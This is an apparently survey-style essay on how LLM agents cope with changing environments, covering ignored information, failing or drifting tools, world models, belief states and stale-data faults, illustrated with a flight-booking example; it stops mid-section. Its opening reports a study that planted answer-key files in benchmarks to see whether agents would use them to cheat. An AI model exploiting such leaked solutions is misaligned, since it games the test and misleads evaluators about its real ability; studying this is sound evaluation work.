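An agent that receives new information may not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) put complete solutions into three benchmarks and recorded whether agents saw them and then tried to use them. In the coding and command-line tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the help text listed a command that returned the complete solution.

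| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning with extra training. In AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model called the command in 0.5% of runs.

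Reluctance to cheat, which would be good behaviour, probably doesn't fully explain why an agent might ignore an answer key. When Engländer and colleagues gave coding agents a file-editing tool in addition to the command line, the agents were less likely to use the solutions they had found, although the tool has nothing to do with honesty. The team suggests that agents fall back on learned routines when a familiar tool is available. The solutions were there from the start, so the experiment shows agents overlooking a clue rather than missing a change. But an agent with this habit could also read a strike warning above the flight results and still book the 07:30 flight.

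The team tried three remedies. Taking away the editing tool roughly doubled the rate at which coding agents used what they had found, but lowered their success on the tasks. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used a solution after seeing it in 18% of runs with low effort and 46% with high effort. It made almost no difference on AppWorld. Instructions to explore before acting raised success on the unmodified benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points, so they are worth including in any case. Even with the best settings, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

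### Keeping to a tool that has stopped working

A tool can fail halfway through a session even if its name and description stay the same. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychology test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents handled 90 scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked at any time. The group that worked could change after requests 15, 40 and 65. Calls to the other two groups returned a plain failure message.

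Ye measured how many requests the agent completed and how accurately it chose tools. To calculate accuracy, Ye multiplied together the shares of calls that went to the working group of tools after each change. For example, an agent that always calls both the working tool and one broken tool has a share of 0.5 each time, so its accuracy after two changes is 0.25 even though it completes every request.

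The completion columns cover the period after request 40 and compare cases where the same group of tools kept working with cases where an unfamiliar group took over. The accuracy columns are averages over all the schedules, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one that told the agent to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Completed, no change (%) | Completed, new group (%) | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, switching prompt |
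|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 66 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's low accuracy with the ordinary prompt came mostly from calling extra tools alongside the working one. This is a reasonable precaution when looking up free slots, but an agent that did the same with booking tools might buy two tickets. The other three models more often failed to call the working group of tools at all. With the switching prompt, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never made this mistake after a change to an unfamiliar group. MiMo V2.5 made it more often (44% of requests, up from 34%), so a weaker model may need the harness to enforce the rule.

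Switching after one failure was right in this test because broken tools failed every time. Real tools also fail occasionally when nothing has changed. Suppose a healthy search tool fails 5% of the time and a broken one 90%, and the agent initially sees a 2% chance that its tool is broken. One failure raises that chance to about 27%, and a second raises it to 87% if the failures are independent. So it makes sense to retry a search once before switching, but not a payment. *DynaWeave* (2026) describes another benchmark, ToolMaze, that includes temporary and permanent faults, as well as faults that produce no explicit error.

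### When a tool's interface changes

An agent may also need to call a tool differently because its developer has renamed a field, rewritten the description or added a similar tool next to it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, made such changes to two sets of tool-calling problems while leaving what the tools do unchanged. On 300 problems drawn from conversations, they also tested each kind of change separately with the small model Qwen3.5-9B:

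| Change | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 1.3 |
| Renamed fields | 0.7 |
| A similar tool added | 4.7 |
| All three | 5.0 |

The extra tool caused most of the errors. The model saw only the new interface when it made each call, so it failed mainly because the choice of tools was more confusing, not because it remembered the old version. An agent in a long session might do worse, because its context contains many calls in the old format that it could copy.

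The proposed remedy checks each call against the current interface before running it. If the tool's name or a required field is missing or wrong, the model receives a list of the errors and one chance to repair the call. If the model named no tool, it must first choose one from the current list.

| Test | After the change (%) | Plain retry (%) | Check and repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (300 problems) | 71.7 | 72.7 | 81.3 |
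| Single requests (200 problems) | 58.0 | 61.0 | 80.5 |

The plain retries come from separate runs with slightly different starting scores, but the gap is far larger than that difference. The repairs fixed 52 of the 67 failures that the changes had caused, as well as some calls that the model had got wrong before any change, and they broke no correct calls. They added a third to a half to the tokens used by the original calls. But with Llama 4 Scout, the method recovered only one of 11 failures because the model often failed to name a tool. The changes lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%, which left little to repair, so stronger models may lose little to changes like these.

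This kind of check can't catch a change in what a field means. If the flight search switches from local time to UTC, the agent's calls stay valid, but in summer every British departure appears an hour too early. A harness can compare the tool descriptions with the previous version and show the agent what changed, which helps if the developer documented the switch. If not, the agent can still catch the switch by occasionally repeating a search whose answer it already knows.

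## Predicting outcomes, including errors, interruptions and ambiguous states

Even if an agent has just repeated its flight search and found the seat free, its booking call may fail, or the connection may drop when the booking is half done. A world model predicts the observation or state that will follow a given action, so the agent can take the predicted result into account before it acts.

A language world model makes this prediction as text. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, write it as

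$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\leq t}, a_{\leq t}).$$

Here $c$ is a description of the environment, $o_{\leq t}$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and $a_{\leq t}$ is the sequence of its actions, including the one it is considering. The output $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation, and $\theta$ is what the model has learned. For the flight agent, the inputs are the search results and a proposed booking call, and the output might be the text of a confirmation page.

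### Predicted text and tracked state

The message a tool returns is not the same thing as the state it leaves behind. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) separates the two. With a finite number of states, its formula is

$$P(o' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} \Omega(o' \mid s')\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

As in the POMDP, $T$ is the transition probability, and $\Omega$ is the probability that the new state $s'$ produces the observation $o'$. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, if a booking call times out, the agent reads "request timed out" whether or not the airline has issued a ticket. A language world model could predict that message word for word without predicting whether the user has a ticket.

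An agent can instead track the state as a list of facts, such as "ticket issued: yes", and update it after each action. A program can compare this list with the airline's records more easily than it can compare free text. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts belong on the list, while free text can describe anything. With either method, a real environment's state may be too large for a prompt, so a fixed context can omit evidence the agent needs to make a prediction.

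### A booking call that times out

Suppose records of past calls give these probabilities for the 07:30 flight:

| What happens | Message | Ticket issued? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking succeeds | Confirmation | Yes | 0.90 |
| Another customer has taken the seat | Sold out | No | 0.02 |
| The call fails before the booking | Timeout | No | 0.05 |
| The booking succeeds but the reply is lost | Timeout | Yes | 0.03 |

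A world model that returned only the most likely outcome would always predict a confirmation. This would be right 90% of the time but wouldn't help in the other 10%.

If the call times out, only the last two rows remain possible. Their total probability is 0.08, so the chance that a ticket exists is $0.03 / 0.08$, or 37.5%. If the flight has plenty of seats and a retry goes through, retrying without checking has more than a one-in-three chance of buying a second ticket. The agent should therefore look up the user's bookings before it tries again.

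If this was the last seat, the mistake takes a different form. Suppose there is a 5% chance that another customer has bought the seat since the timeout, and that the retry itself gets an answer. The retry will return "sold out" if the first call worked, and also if it failed and someone else then took the seat. The chance that the user already has a ticket is now

$$\frac{0.375}{0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.05} \approx 0.92.$$

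An agent that took "sold out" at face value would probably buy the 18:40 as well, and the user would have two tickets.

The lookup can be wrong too, because a new booking may take a while to appear. If the lookup shows an existing ticket 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that a ticket exists from 37.5% to about 3%. If the agent reads the user's list of bookings before it makes the call, it can recognise a new entry afterwards.

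### Errors as possible outcomes

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) tests a world model that gives errors their own probabilities. The model predicts what a machine-learning program will print, including any error message, without running the program. It first outputs one of 82 labels, of which one stands for a run without errors and the rest for different kinds of error. The probabilities of these labels form a list much like the booking table. If the most likely label's probability is below a set threshold, the agent runs the program.

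Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on records of 497,056 programs. On 1,700 new programs, its predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% and its error label was correct for 86.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that they prompted but did not fine-tune, reached 41.1% and 57.2%. They kept failed runs in the training data because a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent most needs a prediction. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

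The agent runs a program when it is unsure, which is sensible because a failed run wastes only computing time. An agent that books flights can't test a purchase this way, because the test could spend the user's money.

A prompt can also ask for realistic predictions. The instructions in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) require the model to predict bad outcomes faithfully, including actions that are invalid or change nothing. The list of outcomes should also include wrong results that look normal, such as a fault in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) where a returned value is wrong but keeps its usual format. A booking confirmation for the wrong Friday would be another example, so the 0.90 in the table may need to be split to account for it.

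### Events that arrive before an action finishes

The formula for a language world model includes the agent's actions but has no separate term for anyone else's. One way to add outside events is to give the prediction the length of the action, $d$, and sum over the events $e$ that might occur in that time:

$$P(o' \mid h, a, d) = \sum_e P(e \mid d)\, P(o' \mid h, a, e),$$

where $h$ is the history and one of the possible "events" is that nothing happens. If the last seat has a 5% chance of selling each minute and the booking call takes 24 seconds, the chance of losing the seat during the call is $1 - 0.95^{0.4}$, or about 2%. This is the "sold out" row of the table. If the agent last checked the seat a minute before it made the call, the figure rises to about 7%. A fixed table of outcomes would miss this difference.

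If the user writes "Make it Paris instead" during those 24 seconds, the airline is just as likely to issue the London ticket, but the user no longer wants it. The agent therefore needs to record what each event changes and when it arrived, and to mark the booking as in progress until the airline answers.

This design is a proposal. MLE-World comes closest, because it receives a time limit and can predict that a program will exceed that limit, but nobody else interferes with those programs. A simulator with scheduled events, such as Gaia2, could supply data for a proper test.

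### Several possible states at once

After a timeout, the agent should keep track of both possible states, and how likely each one is, until it learns more. If the booking went through, the user has a ticket for the last seat and £140 has left their account. If it didn't, no money has moved and the seat may still be free.

The agent has to assign a probability to each whole state, rather than to each fact separately. Suppose it stored a 37.5% chance that the ticket exists and a 59% chance that the last seat is still free. Multiplying the two would give a 22% chance that both are true, which is impossible because the ticket would have taken that seat.

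*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that LLM agents lack a "sufficient statistic" of their history, a summary that keeps all the information relevant to predicting the future. It claims that no amount of reasoning over raw text can replace Bayesian updating. That seems too strong, since a model that has the four probabilities can do the timeout calculation in its reasoning. But it can't get those probabilities by rereading the timeout message.

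Dong and colleagues have tested weighted states for representing what a user might want, but using them to represent the possible results of an interrupted booking is still only a proposal.

### A source and a time for each fact

An agent can easily mistake its own prediction for something it has observed. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe an agent that predicts that a door will open, doesn't check, and then plans its next steps as if the door were open. Storing a source and a time with each fact would help prevent this:

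| Fact | Value | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | London | User's message | 10:00 |
| Seats left at 07:30 | 1 | Flight search | 10:04 |
| Booking call | Sent, no reply | Harness log | 10:05 |
| Ticket for the 07:30 | 37.5% yes, 62.5% no | Estimate from past calls | 10:06 |

The last row is an estimate, so the agent should not tell the user that the flight is booked or arrange a taxi for it. The agent can also use the times to decide when to re-read a source.

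Researchers have tested only part of this design. The StateForge system kept the user's statements separate from conclusions drawn from them, but its results don't isolate the effect of that separation. No study in this literature has directly tested the proposal to add a time to every fact, which would take only a few extra words each.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen-AgentWorld to predict observations in seven domains: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. In the last three, it works with text descriptions of the screen. Training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages:

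1. The model learned to predict the next observation from recordings, and also read reference material on subjects such as law and medicine.
2. It trained on 7,094 examples in which written reasoning came before the prediction.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that resembled the real observation. A language model acting as judge supplied 90% of the reward and automatic checks supplied 10%.

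A judge scored each of 2,170 test predictions on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality by comparing it with the real observation. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. This training raised the larger version's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller version's from 47.7 to 56.4.

These scores are not percentages of correct predictions. In the terminal tests, the judge accepted any plausible contents for a file that the model had not seen. Plausible contents are good enough for a practice environment, but an agent booking a seat must predict correctly whether the seat exists. Factuality was the weakest of the five measures, and web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8.

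A separate set of automatic tests checked whether the model predicted an error when an action should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage each model passed.

| Domain | Before world-model training | Qwen-AgentWorld | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 73.6 | 75.7 | 84.5 |
| Terminal | 65.7 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Software projects | 56.7 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
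| Android | 65.1 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Web browser | 68.0 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Desktop | 54.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

Training helped in every domain, but GPT-5.4 was still better in four of the six. All of these errors follow from the state before the action, so a careful model could predict them, but it couldn't predict a lost connection this way. Zuo and colleagues also excluded runs disrupted by web errors from the training data for phones, browsers and desktops. They removed single steps where the screen didn't change, usually because the system was slow, so that the model wouldn't learn to copy the previous screen. These filters make sense for learning what actions normally do, but they remove many of the ambiguous failures that an agent encounters in use.

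A simulator can let developers request failures, including errors, missing results and partial failures. Training an agent on simulated tool calls without such requests lowered its score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5%, while training with them raised it to 36.1%. On the MCPMark benchmark, the score rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without requested failures and to 33.8% with them.

World-model training also improved the model's own performance as an agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and the share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting a new address. The original model predicted that changing the mail routing would fix this and kept trying variations until time ran out. The trained model correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the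 routing, so it changed the list of valid recipients instead.

Training agents to predict every detail of the next screen may not be the best approach, since many details don't affect what the agent should do. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), agents first stated what they understood and what they were unsure of, and the training targets came from those statements. This consistently worked better than training on the next observation, but all the trained models were Qwen models.

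### A language model paired with a state predictor

Song and Cai compare two ways to predict the next state. In an agentic world model, the language model that plans the task also predicts what each action will do. In a parametric world model, a small, separate network trained on recorded state changes makes the predictions. They represent each task as a graph of steps, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped.

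The last two statuses call for different actions. If the hotel is full, the booking has failed and the agent should find another hotel, but if the user no longer wants one, the agent should skip that step. None of the five statuses fits a booking call that timed out, so an agent that books flights would also need an "unknown" status.

Their hybrid planner uses both kinds of model:

1. For each available action, the small network predicts the next state and estimates whether the action is valid, how risky it is and how much it would help.
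2. The language model sees the most promising and the riskiest actions with these predictions. It chooses an action and makes its own prediction of the result.
3. A program compares the two predictions. If they differ a lot, the language model revises its prediction or its action. If they differ somewhat, the program treats the action as riskier.
4. The language model reconsiders any risky action. The agent then acts and reads the real state.

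For the comparison, let $A$ be the set of steps whose status the language model expects to change and $B$ the set the network expects to change. Their agreement is

$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the language model predicts that a booking call will change the flight and the taxi, and the network predicts that it will change only the flight, $C$ is 0.5. The formula compares only which steps change, not what they change to, so $C$ would be 1 even if one model predicted that the booking would be completed and the other that it would fail. A booking agent should also compare the predicted statuses.

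Song and Cai measure the hallucinated-state rate, the share of predicted statuses that are wrong. Most of their tests used a program that imitated GPT-4o mini. In those tests, a language-model planner succeeded in 66.8% of tasks and got 20.5% of statuses wrong, while the hybrid succeeded in 83.8% and got 7.9% wrong. The best planner that used only the small network got 6.0% of statuses wrong but succeeded in only 62.5% of tasks.

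In tests with GPT-4o mini itself on the same kinds of task, both the language-model planner and the hybrid succeeded every time. The hybrid still reduced wrong statuses from 17.6% to 3.5%, using about 20% more tokens. The evidence that it tracks the state better is therefore stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks. The network learned from perfect records of every change, which an agent would rarely have for an airline's system.

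### Learning from refused steps

When a prediction turns out to be wrong, the agent has to change its plan. In *World State Generator*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) train a model for this job. The model writes the plan as a series of states that should become true, rather than predicting what a tool will return. Another model then checks each state against what happened.

In one example, the plan is to locate an invoice and then submit it for payment, but the payment tool rejects it because it is still a draft. The model keeps the first state, which is already complete, adds the state "the invoice has been approved" before the submission, and continues.

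To collect training data, Jeong and colleagues ran agents 226,316 times in simulated environments from seven domains. The environments rejected at least one planned state in 75.3% of runs, and the agents attempted 775,180 repairs. For training, the researchers kept 238,563 repairs after which the agent reached at least one of the new states.

Training two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, raised their scores on seven public benchmarks by 3.4 to 31.9 points compared with prompting the same models to repair their plans. The largest gain was Qwen3.6-27B's rise from 16.1% to 48.0% on PlanBench-XL. On REAL, a benchmark of simulated websites, the prompted Gemma model merely reworded the refused state in 38% of its repairs, compared with 19% after training.

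The method treats a refusal as evidence of a rule that the plan missed. This works for the draft invoice, but a timeout isn't evidence of a missed rule, and adding a step to the plan won't reveal whether a ticket exists. The checking model also makes mistakes. In a review of failed runs on two benchmarks, it had rejected a state that was already true in 20% of cases. A flight agent that made this mistake could buy a ticket the user already has.

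### When the agent's picture of the state is wrong

A reasonable plan can fail because it starts from the wrong state. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested how often an agent has the state wrong before it makes its first invalid move. The agents moved objects between containers, crossed rooms with locked doors or ran chains of tools. After every step, the agent updated a written record of the state, and a program compared that record with the true state.

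The analysis covers failed runs near the difficulty at which success dropped sharply. In 71% to 78% of them, depending on the model and environment, the record became unreliable before the first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the object puzzle, the record's accuracy fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action.

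Success also fell abruptly as the agents had more to track. Haiku always solved puzzles with five rooms, containers and objects but never those with twenty or more. When few conditions linked the steps, its estimated limit was about 14 items, compared with 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama 3 70B. These are small or older models in simple environments, so the limits won't apply to current agents. The bad record came before the bad action, which doesn't prove that it caused the action. But the order suggests that a harness could catch some failures early by comparing the agent's record with the real environment every step or two.

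An agent can also have a false belief about a rule, such as thinking that a "hold" button reserves a seat when it only saves the search. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied such beliefs in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. People explained their reasoning aloud as they played, and the researchers compared these explanations with the written records of models that used special harnesses.

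| In successful games | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 144 | 119 |
| False beliefs about rules, later corrected | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal, later recovered | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |

The rates are similar, but they cover only finished games, so they leave out false beliefs that may have kept other players from finishing. Models showed many more false beliefs than people, possibly in part because models write down their conclusions, while people leave many unspoken. People also said more often that they didn't understand a rule (79 times, compared with 29 for models).

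Models also sometimes lost correct beliefs. With the benchmark's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra later departed from 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly worked out, compared with 4 of 132 with a harness that preserved more of its reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two sets of records show different amounts of reasoning, but it gives some support for storing confirmed rules outside the conversation.

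### Predicting or looking

An agent should look up anything it can read quickly and predict only the effects of actions it hasn't taken. For example, a flight search takes about a second and returns the seats that are left, while a world model can only generate plausible ones.

Prediction is more useful when trying an action takes hours. Ko and colleagues had agents compare several programs by their predicted output and run only some of them. With the same 12-hour limit, the best of these agents scored 22.1% higher on average than an agent with no world model, and spent less time on real runs.

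Errors add up when an agent predicts several steps ahead. If each prediction has a 78.3% chance of being correct, as in the Qwen-AgentWorld test, and errors are independent, three in a row will all be correct only 48% of the time. In practice, one wrong prediction often makes the next more likely to be wrong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without predicting accurately over long periods or after unfamiliar actions. Checking the real environment after each action keeps an early error from affecting later predictions.

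Rare failures are hard to learn from records. An outcome with a 3% probability will be missing from about one in twenty sets of 100 calls. A log that records only "timeout" also can't show how often a ticket existed, so someone has to check the bookings afterwards and record the results. Until that is done, the 37.5% in the flight example would be a guess, and the agent should check for a ticket anyway.

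An agent given a world model won't necessarily use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents that consulted the model more often had lower success rates. Harder tasks may have prompted more consultations, so this doesn't prove that the model's predictions hurt performance.

The best argument for a world model is that it can predict the results of actions an agent can't safely try, such as sending a payment. Zuo and colleagues cite irreversible operations as one reason to simulate an environment. But such actions also leave few real results for training the model or checking its predictions, so the predictions are hardest to check where a mistake would do the most damage. Some services offer a test mode or a free hold, which lets the agent observe a real response without spending the user's money.

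## Acting on information that may be out of date

An agent acts on facts it read earlier, which may have changed since. Suppose the flight agent finds the 07:30 at £140, reasons for ten seconds about whether it suits the user, and then books. If the fare rises to £210 in those ten seconds and the booking service charges the current fare, the user pays £70 more than the agent expected. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. It can occur in any system that several people or programs change at once, even if all of them behave correctly.

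Checking a fare again just before booking shortens the gap between check and booking, but the fare can still rise in that gap if the two are separate calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the time between two dependent tool calls in an agent built on GPT-4o. It averaged 1.70 seconds, because the model had to read the first result before making the second call. Merging the two tools into one cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with such a gap barely helped, since 53 of 66 plans still had one, compared with 55 before.

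### Whether agents look again

Agents don't reliably recheck a fact on their own. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on booking clinic appointments in a system that changed a session's location after the agent had read it. The system didn't announce the change, but the agent could reopen the record at any time.

| What the confirmation page added | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
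| Nothing | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the record | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs where it was given just a reminder. In a second task, the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 reopened the policy every time and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy. The instructions for this task mentioned the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to check.

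A harness should therefore show the model the current value instead of telling the model to look it up. But the value can also change while the model reads it, so the final action still needs its own check.

### Three checks in the same step as the write

A database can check a record and change it in one indivisible step. The booking call might mean "sell this seat if it is free and costs at most £140", and no other program can alter the record between the check and the sale. The designer has to choose what to check:

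- **System-wide check:** has anything changed? The database keeps one counter that rises with every change, and the write goes through only if the counter hasn't moved since the agent's read.
- **Version check:** has this record changed? Each record has its own version number, which must still match the one the agent read.
- **Condition check:** is the action still safe? Let $P(u,s)$ be true when action $u$ is safe in state $s$. The database evaluates $P$ on the current state and ignores changes that leave it true.

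*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a data snapshot, which is a saved copy of a dataset. An agent is about to promote the snapshot for general use. The agent has read version 17 of the record, which lists the snapshot as validated, permitted and not yet promoted.

| Change before the promotion | System-wide check | Version check | Condition check |
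|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone adds an audit note; record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere; record stays at version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

A version check can't distinguish the audit note from the failed validation, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. Similarly, a flight record might get a new version when the airline changes the gate, but a gate change doesn't justify canceling a booking.

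### What ShiftGuard measured

Zheng and colleagues built a test called ShiftGuard around 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) and replayed each proposal under every check. In November 2026 they added tests on the PostgreSQL database. In these tests, a second program made its change at the worst possible moments, including between the check and the write when these were separate steps.

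The table covers 3,520 scripted attempts for each method. An attempt counts as a safe completion if the system ended in the right state, even if another program's change produced that state.

| Method | Unsafe writes (% of attempts) | Harmless changes blocked (%) | Safe completions (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then write separately | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| System-wide check | 0 | 100 | 29.0 |
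| Version check | 0 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Condition check | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |

The design of the test largely determines these percentages. Harmful changes made up 1,600 of the 3,520 attempts, or 45.5%, and all of them got past the separate check. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 altered the record itself, so the version check blocked 80%. The results confirm which changes each check stops, but not how often harmless changes occur in real systems. If most changes to a record matter, a version check will block few attempts unnecessarily.

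The 45.5% figure also overstates the everyday risk of a separate check. When other programs wrote at random times, checking and then writing was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the check ran after the simulated reasoning and immediately before the write. Writing with no new check was unsafe in up to 66%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking after the model has finished reasoning. Combining the check with the write removes the remaining risk. This took well under a millisecond in this test and is worth doing for payments and deletions.

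Another option is to lock the record so that other programs have to wait. In ShiftGuard, a lock that began after the reasoning and lasted only for the write also prevented unsafe writes. Locking a flight while a model reasons or a user decides would hold up every other customer, so a seat hold with a time limit is more practical.

### Who remembers the version number

A version check requires the version number of what the agent read. In one setup, the model wrote this number into its proposal, and 4.9% of replayed decisions led to unsafe writes. When the software recorded the number at the time of the read, none did.

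The errors came from models miscopying the version number. Suppose the record is at version 17 but the model writes 18. If validation then fails and the record moves to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes through. Phi-4-mini wrote a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B nearly always copied the number correctly and had few unsafe writes. Larger models would probably make fewer copying errors too, but the harness already has the exact number, so the model doesn't need to copy it.

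The models' stated confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as guessing, so it could not replace a check. 87% of proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better. A model's confidence can't reflect a change that happens after its last read.

What the software returns after a block also matters. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices in cases where trying again was never safe:

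| Notice after the block | Models tried again (%) |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2 |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6 |
| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2 |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6 |

"The fare is now £210, above the £140 limit" is therefore a better error message than "version conflict".

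### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition check covers only the conditions someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside the list, such as an expired approval or a newer snapshot that someone had already promoted. The condition check missed all five. The system-wide and version checks stopped the three that altered the record. No check caught the other two, a new reference to a file and an exhausted quota, which changed only other tables.

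The version check is therefore safer when the list of conditions is incomplete, though it blocks more useful work. One compromise would be to list the fields that can change harmlessly, such as audit notes, and block the action if any other field has changed in a way the conditions don't cover.

A condition added to make an action safe can itself be checked against out-of-date information. To stop the agent from deleting a file that something still uses, Zheng and colleagues added "no references exist" to the deletion step. This worked if the reference was already saved, but if another program was still saving it, all 100 test deletions went ahead because the database checked the references as they were before the save. The fault disappeared only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so the fix requires every program that adds references to use the lock.

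The same problem arises when the relevant facts are in separate systems. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an £80 refund awaiting approval under a £100 limit. If the customer's display name changes, the agent only needs to update the name. The refund is still valid if the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid the refund. The paper's system, ATR, records which facts each decision depends on and rechecks only the conditions that a change affects.

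In its developers' tests, ATR kept the original action in all 84,000 runs where that action was still valid, while a simpler system that started over after any version change did so every time. Those runs repeat a few cases with rules the developers wrote, so they mainly show that the software follows its rules. A more informative test attempted 100 refunds after the limit had fallen too low to allow them. Checking only the order's version let all 100 through, because the limit was in a different record. Checking the limit's version in the same step stopped them all. A travel agent has the same difficulty if the airline's system stores the fare and the employer's stores the budget, since neither system can check the other's record as part of its own write.

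### Pages that change before a click

Agents that work through a browser usually can't add conditions to a write. They look at a page, reason for several seconds and then click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent was about to click.

In a test of ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, seven clicked the wrong thing when the layout shifted because they located their targets by screen coordinates. The other three selected page elements by name or identifier, which still worked after the element moved. All ten failed when a price changed or a login code expired, because the right button then did the wrong thing or no longer worked.

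Their remedy records changes to the page while the model reasons. Just before the click, it checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the click and alerts the user. On one of the agents, this check reduced the share of cases with a fault from 100% to zero, while a prompt telling the agent to be careful made no difference. The time between checking the page and clicking fell from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Some gap remains because browsers can't check a page and click on it in one step.

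Cancelling a click does not complete the task, however. Like a system-wide check, the validation can also stop the agent over a harmless change, such as an advertisement refreshing. It detects only changes that reach the page, so it will miss a fare increase on the airline's server if the page still shows £140.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents NightWatch, a system that tries to separate relevant changes from harmless ones. A small model monitors the screen and estimates whether, for example, a dialog has appeared or the button the agent is about to click is still there. NightWatch can interrupt outdated reasoning or cancel a pending click. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, it raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of only about two tasks.

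Sometimes the agent can correct a pending click instead of cancelling it. In one test in *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), an agent had to click a moving balloon. Aiming at the balloon's latest position instead of its original one raised success from 0% to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. Updating the position is safe because the target is still the same balloon. But if the fare next to a "Buy" button rises, the agent has to decide again whether to buy, even if the button hasn't moved.

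### Making a retry harmless

An idempotency key stops a retry after a timeout from buying a second ticket, which a check in the same step as the write doesn't do. The key is a unique identifier that the harness attaches to the booking and sends again with every retry. If the service has already processed that key, it returns the earlier result and makes no new booking.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the details of the call:

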